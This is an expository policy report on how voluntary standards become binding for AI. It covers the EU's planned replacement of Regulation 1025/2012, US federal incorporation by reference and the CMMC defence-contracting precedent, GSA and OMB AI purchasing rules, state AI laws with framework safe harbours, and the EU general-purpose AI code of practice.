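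On 6 October 2026 the Commission proposed a new regulation to replace Regulation 1025/2012. Slow standard-setting is one of the "Terrible Ten" barriers that the Commission has identified in the EU's single market, as the German occupational safety body KAN explains in KAN's *Standardisation in the context of European policy objectives*. The proposal contains several changes, which EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026) summarises:

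- Requested standards would have clearer deadlines.
- Common specifications would serve as a "targeted fallback measure".
- The Commission could make more use of technical specifications from outside the official European standards system, subject to conditions.
- Companies could use interim documents to support conformity while a full standard was in preparation.
- Other standards organisations could help with urgent or highly specialised work.

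The Commission estimates that these measures would cut the average time needed to develop a standard from six years to four. EN 18286 took less than three and a half years from the first request to citation, and still missed the original start date for the high-risk duties. A four-year average would therefore be too slow for AI unless legislators also requested standards earlier or allowed more time between passing a law and applying it.

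Clearer deadlines will achieve little unless organisations face consequences for missing them. CEN and CENELEC had a clear deadline in 2025, and the main consequence of missing it was a delay to the law. Committees might have a stronger reason to finish if they believed the Commission would otherwise adopt common specifications, even if it rarely had to do so.

Outside specifications could suit AI because some private bodies work much faster than CEN and CENELEC. But a document such as AIUC-1, which changes every quarter, would raise the problem of dated references again. A company that used an interim document instead might build its testing programme around a text that the public enquiry later changes.

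Early reactions to the proposal are mixed. Adach (2026), in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, welcomes it on behalf of OpenForum Europe, which promotes open technology. Adach argues that the 2012 rules have adapted too little to software and other fast-moving technologies, and expects open-source organisations to benefit significantly from the proposal. SMEunited, which represents small firms, warns in a press release, EUbusiness' *New Standardisation Regulation* (2026), that the proposal could reduce small companies' role in standardisation to supporting EU legislation. ANEC had already cautioned that faster procedures must not make the system less inclusive or transparent.

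Parliament and the Council still have to agree on the text, so the new rules will probably come too late for the first AI standards. The Commission's current request to CEN and CENELEC expires on 28 February 2027, and the Commission may well have to extend it under the old rules.

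## How does US federal law turn outside standards into rules and contract terms?

The US federal government makes outside standards binding mainly by writing them into rules or into its own contracts. US federal law has no close counterpart to the EU's practice of citing standards in its Official Journal. For AI, the government has so far relied on contracts, but these rarely refer to an AI standard.

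### Incorporation by reference

Federal agencies normally have to publish their rules in full in the Federal Register, the government's daily gazette. Under the Freedom of Information Act, an agency generally cannot enforce a rule it failed to publish there, unless the person concerned actually knew of it in time. But an agency can include an outside document in a rule without reprinting it, which is called incorporation by reference. The act treats the document as published if the rule names it, the Director of the Federal Register approves, and the document is "reasonably available to the class of persons affected".

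The procedure is in the Office of the Federal Register's *1 CFR Part 51*:

1. In the proposed rule, the agency summarises the standard and explains how interested people can get hold of it, or what it did to make that possible.
2. At least 20 working days before submitting the final rule for publication, the agency asks the Director for formal approval. It must also file a copy of the standard with the Office.
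3. The final rule gives the standard's title, date, edition, author, publisher and identification number. It tells readers that the standard is a requirement and where they can examine or obtain it.
4. The Director approves or refuses within 20 working days of receiving everything.

The Office of the Federal Register's *Incorporation by Reference* (2014) introduced the duty to summarise the standard and discuss its availability, effective January 2015.

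To assess availability, the Director considers whether the people affected can get and use the document, and whether it is complete, easy to handle and properly organised. Part 51 sets no maximum price and does not require free access, which has led to long disputes over copyright. It also does not require the Director to judge the standard's quality, which is left to the agency and to anyone who comments on the proposed rule.

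An incorporation is always a dated reference, because it covers only the edition that the Director approved. To adopt a later edition, the agency must publish a notice in the Federal Register and amend its rule.

The federal safety rules for gas pipelines (49 CFR Part 192), for example, require operators to weld steel pipe using a procedure that has passed tests under the American Petroleum Institute's API Standard 1104 or the boiler and pressure vessel code of ASME, a society of mechanical engineers. Testers make sample welds and break them to see how they fail. Both standards are voluntary on their own, but because the rules incorporate them, an operator that uses an untested procedure breaks federal law and can face civil penalties even if its pipe never leaks. The institute published a new edition of API 1104 in 2013, but the rules still referred to the October 2005 edition for years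 afterwards.

### The preference for outside standards

Federal agencies rely on outside standards partly because the National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995 requires them to use technical standards from voluntary consensus bodies unless this would be unlawful or impractical. The act gave statutory force to a policy in Circular A-119 from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB). The circular's latest revision, OMB (2016), reflects developments in regulation, standards and conformity assessment since 1998. It requires a voluntary consensus body to be open to those affected, balance their interests, follow due process, hear appeals and decide by consensus.

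Agencies' duty to use outside standards is weaker in practice than the statute's "shall use" suggests. *Office of Management and Budget Releases Revised Circular A-119* (2016), from ANSI, the private institute that coordinates American standardisation, describes the duty as an instruction to "consider using" such standards whenever possible. An agency that finds a standard impractical can write its own requirements if it explains why.

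For AI, this preference seems to favour ISO/IEC 42001 over the NIST AI RMF, which did not come from a consensus body. But the preference applies only once an agency has decided to regulate or buy something, and it does not give any agency the power to regulate AI.

### Why no federal rule incorporates an AI safety standard

No federal rule in force appears to incorporate an AI safety standard by reference. The nearest case is probably the Food and Drug Administration's quality rule for medical devices, which has incorporated the 2016 edition of ISO 13485 since February 2026. A company that sells software for finding tumours in X-rays has to follow that standard if the software counts as a medical device, whether or not it uses AI. But ISO 13485 covers medical devices of all kinds and has no requirements specific to AI.

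An agency can incorporate a standard only into a rule that it has the power to make, and Congress has not passed a general AI safety statute. Some agencies can regulate AI inside a product they already oversee, such as a car or a medical device, but none has clear power to set safety requirements for chatbots or general-purpose models as such. Federal testing of the most capable models before release, for example, takes place under a framework that the government describes as voluntary.

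The available documents are also hard to incorporate by reference. Part 51 requires a rule to state that the incorporated publication is a requirement, and a framework as open-ended as the NIST AI RMF is poorly suited to that. A rule that named version 1.0 would need an amendment once NIST finishes revising the framework.

These obstacles matter less than the lack of a statute giving an agency the legal power to make the rule. An agency with that power could incorporate selected clauses of ISO/IEC 42001 or write its own pass marks, and it could amend its rule every few years.

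### How a NIST publication became a defence contract term

The government can set conditions on what it buys without a new statute. The best precedent is in cybersecurity, where a NIST publication became a condition of defence contracts and then the basis of a certification scheme.

NIST published Special Publication 800-171 in June 2015. It covers "controlled unclassified information", which is not secret but which the government restricts, such as technical drawings of a weapon part. The second revision contains 110 requirements, including limits on who can log in, plans for responding to attacks and proof of identity beyond a password. The publication does not bind any company by itself.

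About two months later, in August 2015, the Pentagon made the publication binding on contractors by writing it into DFARS 252.204-7012, a clause in its supplement to the government's general purchasing rules. It later gave contractors until the end of 2017 to comply. The clause also requires contractors to report cyber incidents and to pass its terms on to subcontractors that handle the same kind of information. The Pentagon reorganised its cybersecurity clauses in 2026, but the duties in this one stayed the same, according to JD Supra's *DoD Reorganizes Cybersecurity Clauses in Follow up to FAR ‘Overhaul’*.

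At first, contractors in effect vouched for themselves by signing. In July 2019 the Pentagon's inspector general reported that contractors were not consistently applying the required controls, including basic ones on passwords and authentication. From late 2020, the Pentagon therefore required many contractors to score themselves and enter the result in a government database. If a company fails to meet a requirements worth five points, b worth three and c worth one, its score is

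S = 110 − 5a − 3b − c

Scores range from −203 to 110. Suppose a company fails ten requirements worth five points each, four worth three and twelve worth one. It meets 84 of the 110 requirements, or about three quarters, but scores only 36. By design, the scale deducts more points for gaps that an attacker could exploit easily. However, the score still depends on the company's own assessment of which requirements it meets.

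### What self-assessment missed

Scores gave the government something specific to check, and it could punish false ones under the False Claims Act. The Act makes anyone who knowingly submits a false claim for payment liable for three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each claim. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth. Whistleblowers can bring a case and keep a share of the money, which matters because a company's own engineers are often the only people who know its score is wrong.

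In October 2021 the Justice Department started an initiative to use the False Claims Act against contractors that misrepresent their cybersecurity. *AI supply chain and security*, by the law firm Freshfields, describes a steady series of settlements throughout 2025 with companies that had accepted cybersecurity terms without investing enough to understand and meet them.

In two of these settlements, the self-assessment was far from accurate. MORSECORP, a defence contractor in Massachusetts, agreed in March 2025 to pay $4.6 million. It had reported a score of 104 in January 2021. In July 2022 a consultant it had hired put the actual score at −142, a difference of 246 points on a scale that spans 313. The company did not correct its score until June 2023, three months after receiving a subpoena.

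The other case concerned Georgia Tech Research Corporation, which agreed in September 2025 to pay $875,000. The government alleged that it had reported a score of 98 for a campus-wide computer system that did not exist, while a laboratory working on defence contracts ran without antivirus software until December 2021. Neither case went to trial, so no court tested the government's allegations. Reporting a score for the wrong system would have been a bigger problem than giving a wrong answer on one requirement, but nobody could have detected either from the database.

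Settlements are a poor measure of how common false scores are, because they depend on which employees come forward and which cases the Justice Department chooses. Some broader evidence suggests that the problem persists. In *US Defense Contractors Admit Their CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate*, Poireault (2026) reported in August that contractors doubted their own scores even as those scores reached a record high.

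### Certification and its suspension

The Pentagon's answer was the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), a programme it established in 2019. It has three levels:

- Level 1 covers 15 basic safeguards, which the contractor checks itself.
- Level 2 covers the 110 requirements in the second revision of SP 800-171. Depending on the contract, either the contractor or an accredited outside assessor does the checking.
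- Level 3 adds further requirements for the most sensitive work, and government assessors check them.

The rule that set up the CMMC programme incorporates SP 800-171 by reference, so the publication became part of federal regulations as well as a contract term. The purchasing rule that put CMMC into contracts took effect on 10 November 2025. The first phase relied mainly on self-assessment. In the second, due to start a year later, many more Level 2 contractors would have needed an outside assessor.

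The Pentagon suspended that phase in July 2026, before it began. The Office of the Assistant Secretary of War's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 40* (2026) put the decision into effect. (The Trump administration calls the Department of Defense the Department of War.) Under the memorandum, contracts can still require self-assessment at Level 1 or Level 2, and contractors must still comply with the second revision of SP 800-171. Contracting officers must remove the other CMMC requirements from solicitations as soon as practicable, and from existing contracts by the next option period or routine amendment.

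The suspension therefore left the standard compulsory but removed most of the planned outside checks. Officials gave cost as a main reason. According to SC Media's *Pentagon suspends CMMC phase 2 cybersecurity requirements* (2026), government research suggested that the second phase would drive many companies out of defence work, and one estimate put the cost to small businesses at over $7 billion. Another reason, according to Law360's *DOD's Cybersecurity Program Halt Reveals Compliance Gaps*, is that many businesses were probably struggling to meet the standards already in their contracts. If so, outside assessors would have found many contractors breaching a duty they had accepted years before.

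The Pentagon received more than 1,100 responses to its request for comments. Kirsten Davies, its chief information officer, said in September that over half of the respondents supported the pause (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform*). Assessors asked how the Pentagon would now prove that contractors were following federal policy, and Davies conceded that this was unresolved. She also argued that "compliance doesn't equal security", because a certificate shows a company's position on one day, while security needs continuous attention.

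This is a fair criticism of periodic audits, but a poor argument for going back to self-assessment, which also checks compliance at one point in time and has a worse record. Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reports that in late October a task force outlined short- and medium-term steps to address the programme's problems.

The programme also faced a conflict between editions of SP 800-171. Summit 7's *Why the RFO Ended DFARS 7019 and 7020* explains that the defence clause requires whichever version is current when the Pentagon invites bids, whereas CMMC uses the second revision. When NIST issued a third revision in May 2024, the Pentagon kept the two consistent by issuing a deviation that held the clause to the second. Skadden's *New GSA Guide Imposes Strict Cybersecurity Obligations On Government Contractors* (2026) reports that the General Services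 Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the civilian government, requires the third revision in its updated security guide. A company that sells to both the Pentagon and GSA may therefore have to satisfy both revisions.

CMMC started appearing in contracts more than ten years after the first edition of SP 800-171, and the Pentagon then suspended the main outside check before that check began. This precedent suggests that purchasing power can make an AI standard compulsory quickly, but that reliable checking takes much longer and is easier to abandon.

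### The rules for buying AI

Three OMB memoranda govern federal AI purchasing, two of them from April 2025. M-25-21 covers how agencies use AI. When AI is a main basis for decisions that seriously affect people's rights or safety, it requires agencies to test systems before use, assess their impact, monitor them and provide human oversight. M-25-22 covers how agencies acquire AI, and tells them to write contracts that protect government data, avoid dependence on one vendor and let them meet M-25-21's requirements. These duties fall on agencies, but they will affect vendors when agencies ask them for test results. Neither memorandum makes conformity with the NIST AI RMF or ISO/IEC 42001 a general condition of sale.

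The third, M-26-04 of December 2025, implements an executive order against what the White House calls "woke AI". It covers large language models, the systems behind chatbots, and requires agencies to buy only models that meet two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". Both principles come from the executive order, not from a standards body.

On 20 October 2026 the Pentagon issued templates for putting these principles into its contracts. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) describes a form for choosing which information a vendor must provide, standard wording for inviting bids and standard contract terms. Compliance with the principles is mandatory, but buyers can adapt the wording to the risk of each purchase. The guidance does not resolve the measurement question that NIST raised in 2023. A vendor can provide documents on how it trained its model,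 but there is no agreed test of whether a model is neutral.

### GSA's standard AI clause

GSA has gone further and written a standard AI contract clause, numbered 552.239-7001. The first version, a February draft titled *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (GSA, 2026), took its definition of "American AI systems" from M-25-22. It would also have given the government a licence to use a contractor's AI "for any lawful Government purpose". The second version, in June, dropped that licence and capped some of the contractor's liability (Crowell & Moring, *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback*, 2026). The third and final version took effect on 19 October 2026.

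The clause applies when the government buys a product in which a large language model is a material feature and the model handles government data. It generally does not apply to AI that a contractor uses only internally. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, sets out its main terms on behaviour and safety:

- The contractor must use "reasonable efforts" to make the model answer factual questions accurately and objectively, and the model must acknowledge uncertainty.
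- The contractor has seven calendar days to tell the government about a material change that increases bias, weakens safety guardrails or makes the model perform worse.
- The government can run automated tests for bias, truthfulness, safety and any other factor it chooses.
- The government can suspend use of the model at any time.

Contractors must also report a material violation of the clause within 72 hours, according to the law firm Wiley's alert, *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. The clause uses one outside standard, NIST SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls. It uses the catalogue in a definition to help identify open-source components, not to set a level of security for the model.

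GSA has therefore given itself the right to test models without publishing a pass mark. Under the Chinese standard for chatbots, by contrast, developers know the pass mark and can prepare for the test. Withholding the test makes it harder for vendors to game, but it also leaves them unable to know in advance what would satisfy GSA. Two officials could also judge the same model differently.

| Document | What it asks for | Role of outside standards |
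|---|---|---|
| OMB M-25-21, April 2025 | Agencies test and monitor AI behind serious decisions | No AI standard compulsory |
| OMB M-25-22, April 2025 | Contract terms on data, vendor dependence and high-impact uses | No AI standard compulsory |
| OMB M-26-04, December 2025 | Vendors document that language models are truthful and neutral | Principles come from an executive order |
| GSA clause, October 2026 | Reasonable efforts at accuracy, notice of changes, government testing | NIST SP 800-53, in a definition |

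GSA issued the clause as a class deviation, a change to purchasing rules that officials can apply before formal rulemaking. An earlier GSA memorandum on its deviations, GSA (2026), tells staff to follow the deviation text instead of the published regulation. The Pentagon also used a deviation to strip CMMC requirements from contracts. Deviations suit a fast-moving technology because an agency can correct a bad clause in weeks. But an agency can remove a safety requirement just as fast, so deviations provide less security for anyone who relies on one.

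The False Claims Act also applies to AI contracts, but false claims about many of these terms would be harder to prove than a false cybersecurity score. Someone could check MORSECORP's score of 104 against a list of 110 requirements. Proving that an AI company knowingly lied about its "reasonable efforts" would usually require internal records, and two honest experts might disagree about what was reasonable. Reporting deadlines would be easier to enforce. If a company removes a guardrail in March and doesn't report it until June, the government can prove the delay with dates. A future clause that named a standard with specific tests would also make violations easier for whistleblowers and the Justice Department to prove.

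### Congress's instruction to the Pentagon

Congress has asked for something closer to the cybersecurity model. Section 1513 of the defence policy act for 2026, enacted on 18 December 2025, requires the Pentagon to develop a security framework for the AI it acquires, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513*. The framework would guide new contract rules for companies that develop, deploy, store or host AI for the Pentagon. The framework covers physical security and cybersecurity, such as protecting a model from theft or tampering, but not whether a model gives dangerous advice.

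The act requires the Pentagon to build on existing cybersecurity frameworks such as CMMC, as the title of Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* suggests. The Pentagon must also weigh the benefits of new security requirements against how much they would slow AI development. Congress set no deadline for the framework or the contract rules. It asked only for a plan with timelines and for a status update by 16 June 2026.

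As of early December 2026, the Pentagon does not appear to have published that update, the framework or a draft contract clause. A related provision, section 1512, required a review of how the Pentagon secures its AI, including how closely its practices match industry frameworks. The findings were due by 31 August, according to *The Pentagon is cutting red tape*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, but they do not seem to be public either. Work may be under way inside the department, and some of it may be classified.

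The suspension of CMMC probably makes it harder to extend the scheme to AI. The Pentagon paused outside assessment because it cost small companies too much, and the same objection would apply to AI start-ups. The department also has no settled scheme to extend until it decides who will check ordinary cybersecurity.

A bipartisan Senate bill would create reporting requirements for the Pentagon's large AI contractors, Vincent (2026) reported in October in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*. The bill would also have the Pentagon issue voluntary guidance for them.

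## How do US states give legal weight to voluntary AI frameworks?

Congress has not passed a general AI safety statute, but several states have written AI laws that refer to outside frameworks. Texas makes following a recognised framework part of a legal defence, and Montana requires some companies to consider such frameworks. California, New York and Illinois require the largest AI developers to publish how they use standards, and let federal standards replace some state duties. Colorado passed the strongest reference in 2024, then decided to repeal it before anyone had enforced it.

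### Texas's narrow safe harbour

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since 1 January 2026, mainly prohibits intentional misuse of AI. For example, nobody may deploy a system with the intent to discriminate unlawfully or encourage suicide. Only the attorney general can sue, and must first give the company 60 days to fix the problem. Penalties run from $10,000 to $12,000 for a violation the company could have cured and from $80,000 to $200,000 for one it could not, with up to $40,000 a day for a continuing violation.

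Lawyers disagree about what the act's safe harbour covers. The Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 149* protects a defendant that "discovers a violation of this chapter" through feedback, testing, following state agencies' guidelines, or an internal review process. Compliance with a framework matters only for internal review, which counts if the defendant "substantially complies" with NIST's Generative AI Profile or another recognised framework. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Texas Legislature Passes Comprehensive AI Bill* adopts this reading, and the provision's grammar supports it. DLA Piper (2025) reads the safe harbour more broadly, presenting substantial compliance with a framework as enough to avoid liability. Fryc also describes a defence for companies that comply with one.

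Suppose the attorney general accuses a company of building a tenant-screening tool that intentionally rejects applicants of one race. The company can use the defence without having followed NIST's guidance if it found the problem through its own adversarial testing. If its compliance staff found the problem while reviewing past decisions, it must also show that it substantially complied with the NIST profile or a similar framework. Testing and review are hard to tell apart, so the company's lawyers would probably call the exercise testing whenever they could.

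The act does not expressly require the company to find the violation before the attorney general does. It also presumes that every defendant used reasonable care, whether or not the defendant follows a framework, unless the attorney general rebuts this. Following the NIST profile therefore brings little added benefit in Texas, and even less in private lawsuits, because the defence applies only to actions by the attorney general.

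### What could "substantially complies" mean?

Lawyers generally use "substantial compliance" to mean meeting a rule's essential requirements despite minor lapses. The NIST profile lists 12 risks and just over 200 suggested actions for users to choose from. It has no requirements, so that definition is hard to apply to it.

A court could count the actions a company had taken, but 150 minor ones might matter less than the one it skipped. It could check whether the company followed its own documented process, but a company that had decided to tolerate a great deal of risk might qualify. Or it could ask whether the company took the actions relevant to the violation in the case. This seems the most sensible test, but it is close to asking whether the company was reasonably careful, which is the argument a safe harbour is supposed to let companies avoid.

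An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate would probably be easier to present in court than evidence of following the NIST document, because an independent auditor issues the certificate after checking a company against a list of requirements. The Texas act does not name ISO/IEC 42001, but "another nationally or internationally recognized risk management framework" very likely includes it. A company that wanted the defence might therefore choose ISO/IEC 42001 over the NIST document that the act names.

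The act also specifies the "most recent version" of the NIST profile, so a company that qualifies today may have to change its practices when NIST revises the profile.

### Colorado's references and their repeal

The Colorado General Assembly (2024) required much more than Texas did. Its act covered AI that played a substantial part in important decisions about people, such as hiring and lending. Companies using such systems had to run a risk management programme that was "reasonable considering" the latest NIST AI RMF, ISO/IEC 42001 or another recognised framework at least as strict as the act. The attorney general could designate other frameworks. Some companies with fewer than 50 employees were exempt.

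The act also offered an affirmative defence, which the defendant has to prove. A company had to show that it had discovered and cured the violation through user feedback, adversarial testing or internal review, and that it was "otherwise in compliance with" a framework. The first framework option in the defence required both the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001, although the act accepted either one for the risk programme. A company that had built its programme on the NIST framework alone might therefore have met its duty but failed to qualify for the defence.

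Colorado postponed the start of the act's duties from February to 30 June 2026. CFO Dive reports that Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the act before the duties began, arguing that its central term, "algorithmic discrimination", was unconstitutionally vague. The attorney general then said he would not enforce the act that summer while its replacement was pending, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*.

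The enacted text of the replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, does not mention NIST, ISO or any risk management framework, although secondary sources disagree on whether it kept the reference to NIST. Complying with the new act is also no defence to a violation of other laws.

Most of the replacement act, including its repeal of the old provisions, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Based on the text of the two acts, Colorado's references to NIST and ISO/IEC 42001 therefore appear to remain law until the end of 2026, although the only official who could enforce them has chosen not to.

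The new act gives people specific rights instead. If software materially influences an employer's decision to reject a job applicant, the employer must explain the decision and the software's role within 30 days. The applicant can ask to correct wrong data and can request human review where this is commercially reasonable. An investigator can much more easily check whether an explanation arrived on time than whether a risk programme was "reasonable considering" a NIST document. But these rights help people only after a decision has gone against them. The new act drops the impact assessments and risk programmes that might have led companies to find a biased system earlier.

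### Montana's duty to consider standards

Montana's SB 212, the Right to Compute Act, mainly limits the government's power to restrict private computing. But it also requires companies that deploy AI in critical infrastructure to implement a risk management framework that "considers external standards", in Fryc's summary.

A duty to consider a standard is weaker than a duty to follow it. The operator of a water plant could read the NIST framework, record why parts of it did not suit the plant, and plausibly claim to have complied with the law. An operator that had never looked at any standard would be in breach. The law may therefore make companies think about their AI risks, but probably cannot make them reach a particular level of safety.

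### How a published statement becomes enforceable

California's SB 53, the *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*, regulates developers of "frontier" models, which it defines by the computing power used in training. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks that describes how they approach "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". New York's RAISE Act requires developers to describe how they "handle" the same task, and Illinois has adopted wording close to California's.

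| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties a year later |
| Computing power used in training | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 operations |
| Annual revenue of a "large" developer | Over $500 million | Over $500 million | Over $500 million |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
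| Annual independent audit | No | No | Yes |

None of these laws names a standard that developers must follow. A developer could apparently write that it uses no outside standards and still comply with this part of the law, although the admission would be embarrassing and might be used against it in a lawsuit.

A published framework becomes enforceable when the law requires the developer to follow it. The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538* requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework. If a developer commits in its framework to testing every new model by a method from a named standard, it breaks the law by releasing a model without that test, even though the standard remains voluntary. California also penalises developers that fail to follow their own frameworks.

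Second, the laws prohibit false statements. In Illinois, a large developer may not make a "materially false or misleading statement" about whether it has implemented or complied with its framework. A company that claims to follow ISO/IEC 42001 but has never carried out the internal audits the standard requires could therefore face a penalty. Illinois exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. California added a similar exception to its bill during the legislative process and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

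These rules give developers a reason to keep their commitments vague, because a promise to run a specific test before each release is easy to enforce and a promise to "consider relevant standards where appropriate" is nearly impossible to break. A company can also weaken its commitments later. Illinois requires it to publish the change and a justification within 30 days, but not to get anyone's approval. The main restraint is publicity, which works only if customers, journalists or officials read the documents closely.

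Illinois adds a stronger check by requiring annual compliance audits from 2028. The auditor must have no financial interest in the company. The company must give the auditor the unredacted documents and publish the auditor's report, with redactions where needed. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, explains that the audits test whether companies comply with their own standards. A company with modest commitments could therefore pass more easily than one with ambitious ones.

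The audits required by the Illinois law must also follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Accountants have such standards for financial statements, but frontier AI has no equally settled set. Whoever writes standards that AI auditors widely adopt will help decide what the law requires in practice. In September 2026, California's governor signed one bill on how independent organisations can verify that AI systems comply with state law and another that creates a registry of AI auditors, CIO Dive reports.

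### How a state can give force to a federal standard that does not exist yet

California, New York and Illinois allow a developer to meet some state duties by following a federal standard. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) describes the procedure. A state agency first designates a federal law, regulation or guidance document that is at least substantially equivalent to the state's requirements. A developer then declares that it will rely on that document. The state treats the developer as compliant as long as it meets the federal terms, and a failure to meet them violates state law.

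The inclusion of guidance documents matters most for voluntary standards. Suppose NIST publishes guidance in 2028 recommending that developers report serious AI incidents within 48 hours, and Illinois designates it. The guidance is voluntary under federal law, and the state's own deadline is 72 hours. A developer that elects to follow the guidance but reports an incident after 60 hours breaks Illinois law, even though it would have complied without the election. No federal agency could punish it, but the Illinois attorney general could seek a penalty of up to $1 million.

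In California and New York, a federal document can replace only the duty to report critical safety incidents. Illinois lets it replace the framework and audit duties as well, but to qualify there, the document must cover incident reporting, address catastrophic risk in a way substantially equivalent to the state's act, and require independent audits. Federal guidance that covered only incident reporting could therefore qualify in California and New York but not in Illinois.

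The Illinois act does not make clear whether a designation covers later editions of the federal document. It requires the agency to update its own guidance if the document stops meeting the conditions, which suggests smaller changes would take effect automatically. If so, a federal agency could alter a developer's duties in Illinois by revising a voluntary text. A developer that disliked the new edition could withdraw its election and return to the state's rules.

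Another Illinois General Assembly bill would treat a developer as meeting one of the bill's duties if the developer had a suitable safety protocol and agreed to be bound by safety requirements adopted under Article 56 of the EU's AI Act. Article 56 provides for codes of practice.

### Should following a framework protect a company?

Companies like safe harbours because "reasonable care" is hard to plan for. If the law names a framework, a company can budget for it, train staff and keep records, and has a reason to start before anything goes wrong. A small company that cannot afford lawyers to work out its duties in every state might at least be able to follow one framework that several states recognise. Fryc argues that documented governance also gives regulators a reason to extend good faith, and calls the frameworks "road-tested guides".

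NIST left evaluations of its framework's effectiveness for later, and ISO/IEC 42001 lets a company set its own limits on risk. A safe harbour tied to either could protect a company because it kept good records, even if its product was dangerous. Companies' claims to follow a framework can also be badly wrong, as the cybersecurity scores that defence contractors gave themselves suggest.

The vague wording also gives companies less certainty than promised. A company cannot be sure that it qualifies until a court has decided what "substantial compliance" means, so it may spend money on following the framework and still have to argue that it took reasonable care.

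Texas law and the original Colorado act reduce the risk that companies will comply only on paper, because adopting a framework is not enough for a defence. A company must also have discovered the violation, and Colorado required the company to cure it as well. Both defences apply only to actions by the attorney general, so they do not stop an injured person from suing.

Some bills that Fryc reviews would remove this second limit. Proposals in Illinois, Maryland and Vermont would protect companies from product liability lawsuits if they used external standards. Developers would have to test and audit their systems "consistent with industry best practices" and send the attorney general a data sheet on training data, foreseeable risks and the results of adversarial testing. Companies that only use AI would mainly need a risk management framework that incorporates external standards. A Washington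 state bill would presume that companies following the NIST framework or ISO/IEC 42001 comply with the law. The EU applies a similar presumption to harmonised standards, but neither of these documents was written to implement the Washington bill.

The case against a safe harbour is much stronger for these bills than for the Texas act. If a safe harbour defeats a private lawsuit, the injured person may receive nothing, so legislators should be confident that the framework prevents harm, and they currently have little evidence that it does. A safe harbour would be easier to justify if it required specific tests with published results, or if an independent body checked compliance.

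Critics of the disclosure laws want the government to set requirements itself. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that a federal law should let agencies start formal standard-setting and hold companies to the results, including "minimum safety measures". It also warns that SB 53 depends on the legislature for updates. California's legislature passes hundreds of bills a year and can probably keep up, but Congress would find it much harder. Agency standards would address the problem of companies choosing their own commitments, but the agency would still need reliable ways to measure AI risk.

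### Federal attempts to override state AI laws

Congress can expressly override state laws, and courts can find that a federal law implicitly displaces conflicting state rules. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing AI laws for ten years. The Governor of Texas mentioned the proposal when he signed his state's act, saying it was unclear what federal law would provide. The Senate voted 99 to 1 that July to remove the moratorium from the bill.

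President Trump then signed an executive order in December 2025 directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, but federal pressure can still influence legislators. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) cites the administration's efforts to override state laws as one sign of the concerns about overregulation that led Colorado to rewrite its act. The rewrite removed the references to NIST and ISO/IEC 42001, even though Congress had not overridden the original act.

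Congress had not enacted a comprehensive AI framework by 1 September 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. The firm thinks the clauses on federal standards could help the state laws survive if Congress does act, because a court is less likely to find a conflict when a state already accepts compliance with federal standards. The clauses would not help if Congress expressly barred states from regulating frontier AI.

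Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three frontier laws have created a de facto national compliance standard, since the most advanced models will be available in all three states. This is plausible for published frameworks, because a developer gains little from writing a different one for each state. It is less certain for audits, which only Illinois requires, starting in 2028.

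## How do voluntary codes and tests for the most capable models acquire force?

The state frontier laws require developers to describe how they use standards, but few formal standards exist for the most capable general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. ISO/IEC 42001 covers how an organisation manages AI, and the European Commission's 2025 request to CEN and CENELEC covers only high-risk systems. Governments use codes and testing arrangements instead. The EU has a public code of practice backed by duties in the AI Act. The US federal government has a testing framework that it calls voluntary and has refused to publish.

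### The duties behind the EU code

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. Under Article 53, a provider must keep technical documentation, inform companies that build on its model, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of its training content. The first two duties do not apply to free and open-source models unless they pose a "systemic risk".

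Article 55 adds duties for providers of models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the state frontier laws. The provider must evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and must assess and reduce systemic risks. The provider must also report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and tampering.

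Article 55 leaves open which dangers to test for and how much risk is too much. Under Article 56, the Commission's AI Office therefore encourages and helps organise codes of practice that supply these details. Independent experts drafted the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025. On 1 August the Commission and a board of member states judged it adequate.

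### What signatories commit to

The code has chapters on transparency and copyright, which support Article 53, and a longer one on safety and security, which supports Article 55. A company that signs the safety and security chapter commits to a process with these main steps:

1. It writes a framework that defines tiers of risk in measurable terms, such as what a model can do, and explains what it will do as a model reaches each tier.
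2. It identifies the systemic risks of each model. It must always consider chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of human control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.
3. It tests the model and estimates how likely and how severe each harm is. Independent evaluators must normally test the model too, with some exceptions.
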